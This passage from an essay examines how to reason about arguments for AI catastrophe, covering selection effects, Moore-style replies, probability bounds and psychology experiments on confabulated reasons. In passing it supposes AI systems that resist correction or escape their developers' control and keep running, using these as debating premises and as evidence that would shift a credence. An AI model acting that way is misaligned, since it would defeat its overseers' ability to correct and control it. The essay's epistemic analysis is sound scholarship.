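When an advocate can keep talking until he runs out of points, the fact that he stops is also evidence. In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky explained that your credence should rise with each point, because it rules out the possibility that he had fewer, and then drop sharply when he stops, because he evidently has no more. In the coin example, an advocate who reports every head must report more than five for you to conclude that the coin probably favours heads.

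In 1986 the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts analysed a related problem, in which interested parties can hide information but cannot lie. For example, sellers of used cars might be able to show a buyer an inspection report or withhold it. If the buyer assumes that a car with no report is average, every seller with a better than average car will show the report. The cars without reports are then worse than average, so sellers with the best of those cars will show their reports too, and so on until only sellers of the worst cars withhold them. A buyer who assumes the worst about missing information therefore ends up well informed.

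This works only if the buyer knows that each seller has a report. If many cars were never inspected, a seller with a bad report can pass for one with no report. Readers of arguments about AI usually face the same problem, because an author who doesn't mention an objection may never have heard of it. Readers can learn more by raising the objection themselves. If several do and the author still ignores it, the author probably has no good answer, or thinks the objection is too weak to deserve one.

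Milgrom and Roberts also showed that competition between informed parties with opposed interests can lead even a naive listener to the right decision. Courts rely on this, since for each piece of evidence, either the prosecution or the defence has a motive to present it. Yudkowsky considers two opposed advocates almost as good as one honest investigator when a question has only two possible answers, but notes that real questions often have many sides. If one debater expects extinction and the other expects paradise, both may leave out evidence for the outcomes in between.

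Yudkowsky's *The Bottom Line* contrasts a curious investigator, who examines two boxes to find out which contains a diamond, with an advocate, who argues for the box whose owner pays more. Only the investigator's conclusion depends on how the boxes look.

MIRI passes this test in one respect, because it did not begin with its present conclusion. Its founders wanted to build advanced AI as quickly as possible, and Yudkowsky decided it was dangerous after looking harder at the assumption that it would turn out well. MIRI also did not adopt this conclusion to please Peter Thiel, an early donor who had liked the group's optimism and stopped giving money when he found it too gloomy. It is harder to tell whether MIRI's staff could change their minds again, because an organisation with a firm view tends to attract people who share it.

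Counting an organisation's arguments on each side is a poor test of its honesty. People who think catastrophe is very likely will naturally publish more reasons for expecting it than for doubting it. If a critic takes a one-sided list as a sign of bias, and a balanced list as a sign that the organisation doesn't believe its own estimate, then either list counts against the organisation, just as courts once took both fear and calm as proof of witchcraft.

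Yudkowsky also warns against using selection as an excuse to ignore every unwelcome argument. Selection is most likely to mislead someone who is new to a subject and has heard only one side. A sceptic annoyed by an argument for AI catastrophe has probably already heard her own side's best points, so she has less reason to think the believer is hiding something that would reassure her.

### The same tests for sceptics and industry

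Many engineers at large AI companies know a great deal about how the systems work and are not worried about catastrophe. Their views are evidence, but people also choose whether to take these jobs and whether to stay in them. Suppose 300 of 1,000 engineers become seriously worried, and 200 of those leave for safety organisations or other work. Of the 800 who remain, 100 are worried, so a survey of the company would find 12.5 per cent worried, compared with 30 per cent of the original group. Others may have been too worried to apply. An unworried newcomer will find that most colleagues agree with her and can easily outvote the few who don't.

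AI companies have a motive to publish a decisive objection if they find one, because it could spare them regulation. No such objection has become widely accepted, which is some evidence that their engineers don't have one. The evidence is limited, because a company can also ignore the subject, which is easier than arguing about it and doesn't remind customers of the danger.

Incentives elsewhere push in several directions, and their combined effect is unclear. In parts of machine learning, a researcher who gives a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe may seem like a crank, while one who depends on funders worried about AI may do better with an estimate near theirs than with one much lower or higher. Academics can build careers on warning about new technology, but may struggle to publish on extinction in leading journals. Journalists gain from both frightening and exciting stories. A reader can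 at least avoid counting one opinion several times, since ten engineers who dismiss the risk, or ten activists who fear it, may all be repeating one well-known person.

People who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many believers live, often become more worried about AI. A sceptic can say that people cut off from old friends and surrounded by new ones will adopt all sorts of beliefs, true or false. A believer can say that people need time and receptive company to think through an idea that sounds like science fiction, and that ridicule keeps people elsewhere from trying. Both explanations predict the move towards belief, but they differ more about people who later move away. Those who learned good arguments should keep most of their new credence, while those who responded to social pressure should lose much of it.

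### Keeping sceptics in the room

The simplest way to measure Trammell's effect would be to choose readers at random and pay them to read the whole case and the best case against it. Half would read the opposing case first, and the organisers would count everyone who started. In the five-step example, 17 per cent of these readers would be convinced, compared with 70 per cent in a poll of people who already knew the arguments. That result would show that much of the consensus among the well informed was due to which people had dropped out. It would not prove the case wrong, since random readers may misjudge a difficult argument.

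Random readers will not discover many new objections. Finding them takes people with relevant expertise, a few years to work on the question, and a salary that doesn't depend on what they conclude. Even a critic paid to argue that catastrophe is unlikely would help, because believers already employ people to argue that it is likely.

Some sceptics have stayed to the end of the argument, including the forecasters who spent weeks in an organised debate about AI risk with worried colleagues. In ordinary conversation, a believer can get part of the benefit of such a debate by asking someone who is about to give up which steps she has heard and how likely she finds each one. If a hundred people answered, their doubts could be combined into one case that believers would have to answer as a whole.

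A reader on her own should keep track of her doubts at each step. She can go on to the next step without treating the last one as settled. She can follow the case to the end, agree with the believer in every exchange, and still doubt that all five steps are true.

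## Whether one may reject an argument without finding its flaw

Philosophers have long argued over whether someone who doubts a conclusion may reject the argument for it without finding a mistake in it. In their usual example, a sceptic about the external world argues that you cannot rule out that you are dreaming, and so do not know that you have hands. In the 1939 lecture *Proof of an External World*, the philosopher G. E. Moore held up one hand and then the other, and concluded that things outside our minds exist. Moore was certain that the hands were there and that the conclusion followed, and remarked that people constantly accept such proofs as settling a question.

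Philosophers usually take a more general reply from Moore. He was more certain that he had hands than that all the sceptic's premises were true, so he had good reason to think one of the premises was false, even if he could not say which. Gwern Branwen explains the logic in his essay *One Man's Modus Ponens*. If A implies B, someone who is sure of A should accept B, and someone who is sure that B is false should reject A. Both inferences are valid, so the choice between them depends on whether A or the falsity of B was more credible to begin with.

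### Two explanations for finding no flaw

Kelly (2005), in *Moorean Facts and Belief Revision, or Can the Skeptic Win?*, sides with Moore but admits that it is hard to say how Moore's reply differs from dogmatism. When someone examines an argument and finds no flaw, either the argument has none or she has missed it. If the argument is that nobody knows they have hands, a follower of Moore will always think a missed flaw the better explanation. Kelly calls this an unusually modest kind of dogmatism, because the follower of Moore refuses to change her mind on the ground that her own ability to find flaws is limited, while the sceptic insists that an argument that looks flawless probably is.

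Which explanation is better depends on how likely she thought the argument was to be sound before she examined it, and on how often she misses the flaw in an unsound argument. An argument is sound if its premises are all true and its conclusion follows from them. If she never sees a flaw where there is none, Bayes' rule gives the following credences that the argument is sound after she searches and finds no flaw.

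| Credence beforehand that the argument is sound | If she misses 10% of flawed arguments | If she misses 50% | If she misses them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1% | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| 10% | 53% | 18% | 10% |
| 50% | 91% | 67% | 50% |

Moore's reply belongs in the top row, where even a reader who is good at catching mistakes should hardly change her mind after finding none. It is much harder to justify starting with so low a credence in AI catastrophe, because nobody has seen a civilisation survive superhuman AI in the way that people see their hands every day. A reader who starts at 10 per cent and usually catches mistakes should be at 53 per cent after finding none, so she cannot dismiss the argument as Moore dismissed the sceptic's.

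Kelly also notes that, on the usual view, philosophical arguments cannot overturn facts such as Moore's having hands, but experience or a scientific discovery could. Rinard, in *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense*, doubts this distinction. Science has overturned common sense many times, and scientific arguments rely on philosophical assumptions. If those assumptions are credible enough to help overturn common sense in science, equally credible ones could do so in philosophy. Pickavance (2011), in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*, also rejects Kelly's case against the sceptic, though the title implies that sceptics will almost never succeed in practice. The dispute matters less for AI, because experiments can test some of the claims in the case for catastrophe, such as those about how training works and what systems do.

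### How much doubt the premises must carry

Someone who rejects the conclusion of a valid argument need not know which premise is false, but she has to doubt the premises enough. Adams and Levine stated the rule in 1975. They define the *uncertainty* of a claim as the probability that it is false. The uncertainty of the conclusion cannot be greater than the uncertainties of the premises added together:

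P(not C) ≤ P(not A₁) + P(not A₂) + … + P(not Aₙ)

If the argument is valid and its conclusion C is false, at least one premise must be false. The probability that at least one premise is false is never more than the sum of the premises' separate probabilities of being false.

If someone has 90 per cent credence in each of five premises, their doubts add up to 50 per cent, so their credence in the conclusion must be at least 50 per cent. It can be exactly 50 per cent only if no two premises can be false together and the conclusion is false whenever one of them is. If the premises are independent, the probability that all five are true is 59 per cent, and credence in the conclusion must be at least that high.

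Doubt about a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the total doubt about its premises. This rule is most useful for working backwards from the conclusion. A reader who puts catastrophe at 5 per cent has 95 points of doubt about it, so if she accepts that a five-premise argument for it is valid, she must doubt the premises by at least 19 points each on average. She can reject the argument without knowing where it fails, but she cannot also consider each premise 90 per cent likely, because her doubts would then total only 50 points. Anyone who accepts the 85, 95 and 95 per cent that Soares gave his three premises has 25 points of doubt in total, and must put catastrophe at 75 per cent or more. The doubts in Carlsmith's six-premise version total 215 points, and because this exceeds 100, the rule allows any credence in catastrophe.

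People can disagree with a long argument in a way that looks inconsistent. In 1965 the logician David Makinson described the *preface paradox*, in which an author has checked and believes every statement in a book, but writes in the preface that the book is bound to contain mistakes. The author's beliefs cannot all be true, yet each seems reasonable. They are consistent when stated as credences. If a book makes 300 independent statements and each is 99 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all are true is about 5 per cent. Adams and Levine mention a related puzzle about a lottery. In a lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, each ticket is 99.9 per cent likely to lose, but it is certainly false that they all will, because their 0.1 per cent chances of winning add up to 100 per cent.

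A reader can agree with every page of a long book about AI risk and still reject its conclusion if the conclusion depends on most of those pages being right, because small doubts about each page can add up. She cannot do this with a short argument. If a believer can reduce the case to three premises and she finds each one 95 per cent likely, the thought that "there must be a mistake somewhere" justifies at most 15 percentage points of doubt.

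### Epistemic learned helplessness

The last column of the table describes someone who cannot tell good arguments from bad ones. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* in 2013, after a friend in business complained that he could not find people with the basic skill of believing arguments. Alexander agreed at first, then decided that the skill would be a disaster for most people.

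As a young man, Alexander read *Ages in Chaos*, in which Immanuel Velikovsky rewrote ancient history, and found it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed so devastating that he couldn't believe he had been fooled. The replies to those rebuttals convinced him too, and he kept changing his mind for several more rounds. He stopped after reading other cranks. Each presented seemingly overwhelming evidence, but one traced the story of Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis and another to a change in the Earth's orbit, and they could not both be right. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors of archaeology. In the 2019 repost, he calls this the correct Bayesian response. If false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, a convincing argument is no evidence, and he should keep the credence he started with.

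A person who cannot judge the case for AI catastrophe, an objection to it or the refutation of that objection has to discount all three, so the refutation should not change her credence. A sceptic who rejects the believer's arguments because she cannot judge them, but still accepts other sceptics' replies, is applying this principle to one side only.

She can test whether she is in this position. If five incompatible theories all convince her, she is wrong about at least four of them. She could also read the best case that AI will probably kill everyone and the best case that it will probably be safe, a few weeks apart, and see whether she believes whichever she read last. Alexander trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, but makes an exception for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about.

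Alexander's solution also relied on archaeologists agreeing. AI researchers disagree about catastrophe, and in a survey he later cited, the median researcher put the risk at 5 to 10 per cent. A reader who gives up on judging the arguments and adopts the typical expert's view should therefore accept that estimate rather than one near zero.

### Radical uncertainty and low numbers

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (March 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen gave a different reason not to engage with the arguments. He wrote that when the printing press and fossil fuels were new, nobody had much idea what would follow, and that nobody can foresee the results of AI either. He therefore considered "arguing back" on the pessimists' terms a mistake and recommended "radical agnosticism", which means considering every specific scenario unlikely, including extinction.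 He was especially wary of "a nine-part argument based upon eight new conceptual categories" from an old forum discussion.

Cowen also thought the process of arguing was biased toward pessimism. He argued that destroying things is easier than creating them, and that a story in which everything blows up is easier to tell than one in which a complicated society adapts, so people who keep talking about the future will grow more pessimistic whatever the truth. He offered no data for this. If he is right, a reader has reason to discount some of her growing worry, because conservation of expected evidence implies that she should not be able to predict which way honest inquiry will move her.

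Cowen's historical point is weaker against some premises in the case for catastrophe than against others. Failing to foresee the Reformation was a failure to predict a particular sequence of events, whereas engineers can often say that a reactor design is liable to melt down without knowing how nuclear power will change society. The premise that a system trained in a certain way will resist correction is like the engineers' claim. Premises about how governments will react are more like predictions of the Reformation, so Cowen's doubt applies fully to them. It applies equally to a forecast that people will adapt to AI as they did to printing.

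Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* ("MR" is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is to reason that because nobody has any idea what will happen, it will be fine. Alexander tried three ways of making the argument work and tested them on the imaginary case of a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth.

One reason to reject an argument for AI catastrophe without finding its flaw is that disasters which kill everyone are extremely rare, so only strong evidence should move us from a very low starting figure. But that figure depends on what one counts. Of about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none has wiped out humanity, which would put the risk near zero. Alexander instead counts about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent human species succeeded an earlier one and wiped it out, which would put the risk near 100 per cent. Neither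 comparison is good. No early human species designed its successor, and some may have evolved into it. None of the inventions was meant to outthink its inventors, and even a hundred safe inventions do not imply zero risk from the next. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a chance from a run of identical results, gives 1 in 102.

The second is that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, and so has a 1 per cent chance. Anyone could halve that by listing another hundred outcomes, because the method treats all outcomes as equally likely. The third is that a claim nobody has proved has a probability of zero. Alexander compares this to early 2020, when doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, although nobody had yet studied the question.

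Alexander's own rule has a weakness similar to the second argument's. He says that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50 per cent probability. If she divides the future into catastrophe and everything else, catastrophe gets 50 per cent. If she divides it into catastrophe, muddling through and a golden age, and is equally ignorant about all three, it gets 33 per cent. Because the result depends on how she divides the future, ignorance alone supports neither a low probability nor a high one.

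Alexander also simplified the position of Cowen, who never wrote that everything would be fine, expected serious disruption and had funded some work on alignment. Cowen argued for going ahead partly because the old stability was ending anyway, and because it would be better for America to lead in AI than to let China do so. But those reasons justify going ahead only if the chance of extinction is small enough for the benefits to outweigh it, and Cowen described that chance only as "a distant possibility". Alexander, who put it at 33 per cent, asked whether "distant" meant 33, 5 or 1 per cent. Two months later, in an interview described in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen argued that the worriers needed to make a more convincing case. That demand is fair if there is a good reason to start from a low figure, but Alexander had already asked for that reason.

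### Ridiculed arguments that nobody could answer

Armstrong, who counted the failure of counter-arguments as most of the case for AI risk, wrote in *The failure of counter-arguments argument* that he would have given that failure still more weight if the most prominent AI researchers had seriously tried to refute the case. One could try to settle whether such confidence is justified by checking how often arguments that sound absurd but that nobody can answer have turned out to be right. Armstrong's confidence is reasonable if they usually turn out to be right, and Cowen's dismissal is reasonable if they usually turn out to be wrong.

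Heliocentrism and continental drift, which believers can cite, are not examples of absurd-sounding arguments that had no good answer, because critics of both had good objections. If the Earth moved, the stars should have seemed to shift during the year, and astronomers did not detect that shift until the 1830s. Alfred Wegener could not explain what force moved the continents. Skeptics' examples do not fit either. Phlogiston, caloric and the luminiferous aether were false, but scientists took them seriously for decades. Malthus's argument that population would outrun food predicted the next two centuries badly, but many economists had accepted it.

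The history of nuclear weapons offers closer matches. During the Second World War, physicists on the American bomb project worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. A layman would have called the idea ridiculous and been right, but without a good reason. The physicists dismissed it after calculating that the burning air would lose energy too fast to keep going. Early in the Cold War, Bertrand Russell argued that unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would end in human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government. None of the three came about. People who had assumed that life would go on made a better forecast than Russell, though few could have said what was wrong with his reasoning.

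*Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (Bailey 2023) lists Russell among several failed prophets. In 1963 Russell put the odds at three to one against humanity surviving the century, and five years later the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s. Such a list cannot include a correct prediction of extinction, since nobody would be left to write it down. This problem does not apply to Ehrlich's famines or Russell's world government, which people would have survived to see. They are fair evidence that confident predictions of disaster often fail, but a few examples chosen because they failed cannot show how often.

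### What someone who rejects the argument should be able to say

Anyone can make Moore's reply to any argument. Branwen warns that it can be used to justify fanaticism, and quotes the philosopher Thomas Nagel on Alvin Plantinga's defence of Christian faith. Plantinga compares a Christian to someone who faces convincing evidence of a crime but remembers not committing it. The accused is right to trust that memory over the evidence, but neither sceptics nor believers in AI catastrophe can remember whether superhuman machines turned out to be harmless or lethal. The philosopher Jason Marsh recommends that both religious philosophers and their secular critics stop using such replies until someone justifies them better. The same restraint would suit both sides of the AI debate, since a believer in catastrophe who responds to a good objection with "there must be an answer" is also making Moore's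 reply.

A person who rejects the argument for AI catastrophe without finding its flaw should at least be able to give her credence, say what it is based on, and name something that would change it. She might put the chance of catastrophe at 3 per cent because new technologies have a good safety record. Someone who accepts the argument then knows that refuting her remarks about off switches will do little to change her credence, and that he should ask why she groups AI with those technologies.

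She can refuse to be argued out of her view and still leave it open to evidence. She might add, for example, that she would worry more if, within five years, an AI system escaped its developers' control and kept running for a month. If she thinks this has a 60 per cent chance of happening if catastrophe is coming and a 10 per cent chance otherwise, seeing it should raise her credence in catastrophe from 3 to about 16 per cent. Five years without it should lower her credence to about 1.4 per cent.

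If she can't name anything that would change her credence, she will probably keep whatever view she began with. Alexander noticed this problem with his own advice. People protect themselves by refusing to believe anything that sounds weird, but in some circles the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds weird.

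## Whether the reasons people give are the causes of their beliefs

People who rejected Yudkowsky's ideas about superintelligence sometimes said it was because he had no PhD. In *Is That Your True Rejection?* (2008), Yudkowsky doubted that this was their real reason. The objection did not come up when he wrote about human rationality. If he earned a PhD, he expected the same people to reply that plenty of people have PhDs and that he should come back with tenure at a major university. He thought that listeners match a strange idea to a familiar type, such as science fiction or an end-of-the-world cult, reject it immediately, and look for a justification, such as the missing PhD, only when somebody asks for one.

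One test is to imagine the objection gone and everything else unchanged. If the listener would reject the idea just as firmly, the objection was not what kept her from believing it. Yudkowsky's best example is Eric Drexler, an early advocate of molecular nanotechnology. Critics asked him for technical details and told him to get a PhD. He spent six years working out the details and earned the PhD, but as far as Yudkowsky ever heard, none of those critics changed their minds. MIRI similarly took up a project called OpenCog when people complained that it wrote no software, and made a professor its director of research when they complained about Yudkowsky's credentials. Neither step seemed to help, though association with famous people, such as Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, did.

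These stories are weaker evidence than they look, because Yudkowsky was mostly watching an audience rather than individuals. Suppose 100 people doubt MIRI for ten reasons, with ten people sincerely holding each. Answering one objection would win over ten people at most, and some of them would never hear the answer. MIRI could answer several objections and notice little difference, even if everyone had told the truth.

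One person can also fail the test honestly if she has several reasons and none is decisive alone. Suppose a sceptic would think AI catastrophe as likely as not without any particular reason to doubt it, but has three independent reasons, each of which divides the odds by four. Her odds are then 1 to 64, or about 1.5 per cent. If a believer refutes one reason, her odds quadruple to 1 to 16, or about 6 per cent. She still says that catastrophe is unlikely, so the believer may conclude that she never meant what she said. Refuting the second reason would raise her credence to 20 per cent, and refuting the third to 50. The test is therefore much more informative when it measures credences instead of verdicts. It is a worse sign if she says she has only one reason and then produces another each time one is refuted, since she evidently doesn't know what would change her mind.

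Yudkowsky defined the true reason as whatever was decisive when someone first rejected an idea. But what first made a person doubt AI risk may not be what makes her doubt it now. A student might dismiss AI risk because it sounds like a film, then spend ten years in machine learning and come to doubt it on technical grounds. Someone who wants to persuade her now needs to know about the technical grounds, even though they weren't why she first dismissed it.

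### Guessing at one's own reasons

Psychologists have tested how well people know what influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked whether position might have mattered, nearly everybody denied it.

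People can also reverse cause and effect. In another of these experiments, students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him act friendly, and half saw him act rigid and distrustful. Most of those who saw the unfriendly version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, although these were essentially the same in both. They said these traits had made them dislike him, and denied that disliking him had affected how they judged the traits. Similarly, a reader who finds a writer on AI arrogant might judge the writer's arguments to be poor for that reason, and then sincerely report that the arguments put her off.

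People also reported influences that did not exist. Students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a baby drowns, and some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving out the description made no detectable difference to the passage's emotional impact, but 86 per cent of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect.

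Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a response by judging what would plausibly have caused it, much as an outsider would, rather than by remembering its cause. Their explanations are accurate when the real cause is obvious, and inaccurate when it is less obvious, such as an item's position on a table. This can happen even when people don't want to reach a particular conclusion.

This theory suggests a check on polls of sceptics, such as the British one in which 35 per cent of the least worried said that AI would not want to defeat humanity. Researchers could ask people who have never thought about AI risk to guess why others doubt it. If the guesses matched the sceptics' answers, the answers might still be true, but we would learn little from them that an outsider could not have guessed.

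Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several limits. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they themselves were no better than the participants at predicting what would have an effect. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Position may also have mattered only in combination with something else, in which case a shopper who mentioned another influence could have been right. Critics later reanalysed a related experiment, in which women judged a job applicant, and found evidence that the women had some access to their own mental processes.

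*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study tested whether people know the causes of a decision, not whether they know how they decided. A shopper might have compared the weave of each pair, thought the last one looked best, and reported this accurately. She would be wrong only about why it looked best. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't help a believer predict how a refutation will affect their belief. A sceptic may remember correctly that she weighed an argument about off switches and found it convincing, without knowing that it convinced her because a colleague she admires made it.

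### Defending a choice one did not make

Nisbett and Wilson could show that shoppers as a group were wrong about why they chose, but not which shoppers were wrong, because some would have picked the right-hand pair even if position had no effect. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to identify individuals who were wrong. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

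People noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at once, and no more than 26 per cent even counting cases where they said afterwards that something had seemed wrong. Johansson and colleagues called this failure to notice *choice blindness*. Independent raters found explanations of swapped choices just as confident, detailed and emotional as those of real ones. Some people cited features that only the swapped face had, so those features cannot have been why they chose the other one. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) later replied to critics in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*. They presented the method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's research, which many people had cited but nobody had built into a programme of experiments.

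The experiment shows that a reason can sound sincere and specific and still be false, so a believer cannot tell from a sceptic's manner whether her stated reason is the real one. It does not show that people also invent the reasons for their real choices, since someone might make up a reason when tricked and report a true one otherwise.

Most people care more about their moral views than about which of two strangers is prettier. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements. Some rated general principles, and others rated current issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism. A hidden paper slip then reversed the wording of two statements, so that someone who had opposed monitoring now appeared to support it. The experimenters had people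 read the reversed statements aloud, repeated the apparent opinion to them, and asked them to explain it.

Participants corrected 44 per cent of the reversed principles and 50 per cent of the reversed issues, and 69 per cent of participants accepted at least one reversal. More than half argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Those with stronger opinions on a statement were more likely to notice its reversal, but participants missed almost a third of the reversals even when they had marked the very end of the scale. Those who described their moral convictions in general as strong were no more likely to notice reversals than others.

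In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) report two experiments, with 140 and 232 people, in which a tablet moved two of each person's answers to Swedish political questions to the other side of the scale. People corrected about half of the changes. When they answered again a week later, 41 and 47 per cent of the altered answers they had accepted were on the side opposite their original view, compared with 12 and 17 per cent of the answers the researchers had not altered.

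The researchers asked half of the participants only to confirm the answers they saw, and the other half to explain them as well. Among people who accepted a reversed answer, those who only confirmed it moved about 20 points towards it on a 100-point scale when they answered again a few minutes later, and those who also had to explain it moved about 30. Longer explanations had no clear additional effect.

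Giving reasons for a view can therefore strengthen it, even if the reasons played no part in forming it. Someone with a vague doubt about AI risk may become more doubtful after having to defend her doubt to a believer. A new believer may become more worried after having to explain her worry to sceptical friends. But Strandberg and colleagues measured belief in the position, so their results do not show whether people also become attached to the particular reasons they gave. If they do, refuting a reason that someone first improvised could later affect her belief.

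### Judgements that outlast the reasons for them

The research that most resembles answering a list of objections comes from moral psychology. In 2000, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues told people a story about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who have sex once, by mutual consent. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer answered people's reasons for condemning them, for example by pointing to the contraception if someone mentioned inbreeding.

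At the start, 20 per cent of the participants said that what Julie and Mark did was acceptable, and by the end 32 per cent did. The interviewer had won over a net 15 per cent of those who had condemned it. Many of the rest said they knew it was wrong but couldn't explain why. Haidt called this *moral dumbfounding*, and argued that immediate revulsion had produced the judgement and that people had looked for reasons only afterwards.

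In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) suspected that people had reasons all along and did not believe the story. They asked 24 students how believable it was that the encounter would have no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them, and the average answer was 20 out of 100. They then repeated the interview with 28 students, 21 of whom condemned the siblings. None of the 19 who heard the counter-argument changed their verdict. Seventeen dropped at least one of their reasons, and 15 of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong.

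The interview changed what these students said far more than what they believed. Most were dumbfounded by Haidt's standards, yet all 21 still said they could not believe the encounter would have no bad consequences. When the interviewers pointed out the inconsistency, the students admitted that they should not have given up their reasons. Most explained that they had felt under pressure, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm had occurred.

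The same misunderstanding could easily arise in an argument about AI. A believer asks a sceptic to assume a system much more intelligent than any human, then shows that it could get around each safeguard she suggests. She runs out of safeguards and says she still isn't convinced. Her reason may be that she never believed anybody would build such a system and accepted the assumption only to be polite, but the believer may think she has no reason left. The believer can find out by asking her afterwards how likely she thinks the assumption is.

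The students' disbelief may not have caused their verdict, however. Nineteen of the 21 who condemned the siblings thought the siblings' relationship would suffer, compared with one of the seven who did not condemn them. This could be because expecting harm led students to condemn the act, or because finding the act repellent led them to expect harm. Five of the seven who didn't condemn the siblings also expected some bad consequences, so expecting harm did not always lead to disapproval.

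In a third study, Royzman and colleagues questioned 53 students over several weeks, took account of whether they believed the story and which moral standards they accepted, and estimated the rate of true dumbfounding at about zero. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, found higher rates. They counted people as dumbfounded if they admitted having no reason, which gave rates of 20 per cent among college students and 16 per cent in an online sample. Including people who merely asserted that the act was wrong raised the rates to 32 and 24 per cent. Rates also differed between interviews and computer tasks.

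Part of the disagreement is about what counts as having a reason. *Reasons or Rationalisations* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2019) examined whether concerns about harm guide the judgements of people who seem dumbfounded. Someone who ticks "it could harm them" on a list may be agreeing with a sensible remark that had never occurred to her. There would be stronger evidence that harm guides her judgement if she mentioned it before seeing the list and also condemned other acts with a similar risk. Similarly, if a sceptic says she ignores AI risk because nobody can prove it, a believer could ask whether she demands proof before worrying about pandemics or nuclear war.

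Failing to produce a reason is also weak evidence that someone has none. *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2023) found that people may give fewer reasons when another mental task distracts them. Someone who falls silent in a fast debate may only need time and quiet to say what she thinks. But we would also expect this result if people constructed their reasons on the spot, because that takes effort.

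### From stockings and strangers to AI risk

Most of these experiments involved ordinary people answering questions within minutes, about choices they had little reason to remember. A researcher who has argued about AI for ten years would surely notice if somebody secretly changed her estimate of the risk from 1 per cent to 60. In both of Strandberg and colleagues' experiments, people were more confident of the answers they corrected than of those whose reversal they accepted. In the second, people who did well on a short test of careful reasoning corrected more of the reversed answers. But being involved in politics did not help, so interest in a subject may not be enough.

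It is also easier to notice that a view has changed than to know what caused the change. The researcher could remember her estimate correctly and still be wrong about whether it comes from her knowledge of neural networks or from her first supervisor's opinions. In ten years of thought, she might have corrected a bad first impression, or she might have found better-sounding reasons for it. Studies of quick choices cannot show which is more common, so they give people grounds to ask whether their stated reasons caused a considered view, but not to assume that they didn't.

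Yudkowsky gives a separate argument for expecting hidden reasons in long disputes. If two reasonable people could easily state all their real reasons, they would probably settle the matter at their first meeting. When a disagreement lasts, its sources are probably hard to explain or hard to uncover. They might be an intuition, a professional habit of thought, or a large body of background knowledge. Long disputes therefore tend to be ones in which the important objections are not the short, quotable ones most likely to appear on a list.

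An objection that someone cannot put into words may still be a good one. The philosopher Michael Polanyi pointed out that people know more than they can tell. Someone can ride a bicycle or recognise a face without being able to say how. An experienced engineer may sense that a plan for an AI system will not work and, when asked why, name the first plausible defect she thinks of. Proving that this defect is harmless would not address most of her evidence.

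How much weight an engineer's hunch deserves depends on what it is about. Engineers see many training runs succeed or fail, so they can learn to recognise signs of trouble before they can describe them. Nobody has seen how a superhuman system behaves, so nobody could have learned in the same way to predict whether one will cause a catastrophe. An engineer's unexplained sense that progress will slow is therefore better evidence than her unexplained sense that a superhuman system would be harmless. A safety researcher's unexplained dread is limited as evidence for the same reason.

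Believers have no better access to the causes of their beliefs than sceptics do. MIRI's credibility apparently rose when famous people supported it, although their support added nothing to its arguments. Some people who came to take it seriously may now cite arguments about the goals of AI systems and sincerely think those arguments persuaded them. Others may have joined because they liked the people. A believer can apply Yudkowsky's test to herself by choosing the argument she mentions most often, imagining someone has refuted it, and writing down her new credence. If her credence has hardly changed, she should ask what else she is relying on before she accuses sceptics of hiding their real reasons.

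Answers to such questions are predictions and can be wrong. The students who had not read about the messy crib predicted an effect that did not exist, and a sceptic who says that a good reply about off switches would change her mind may also be mistaken. It is more reliable to refute the reason and then measure what she believes.

Yudkowsky considers it reasonable to ask whether a simple objection is the real one or comes from some intuition or professional habit, but he recommends asking humbly. He advises against publicly speculating about an opponent's psychology because, in his experience, it quickly ruins the conversation. He would leave people to examine the more embarrassing possibilities in private.

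### When the refuted reason was not the real one

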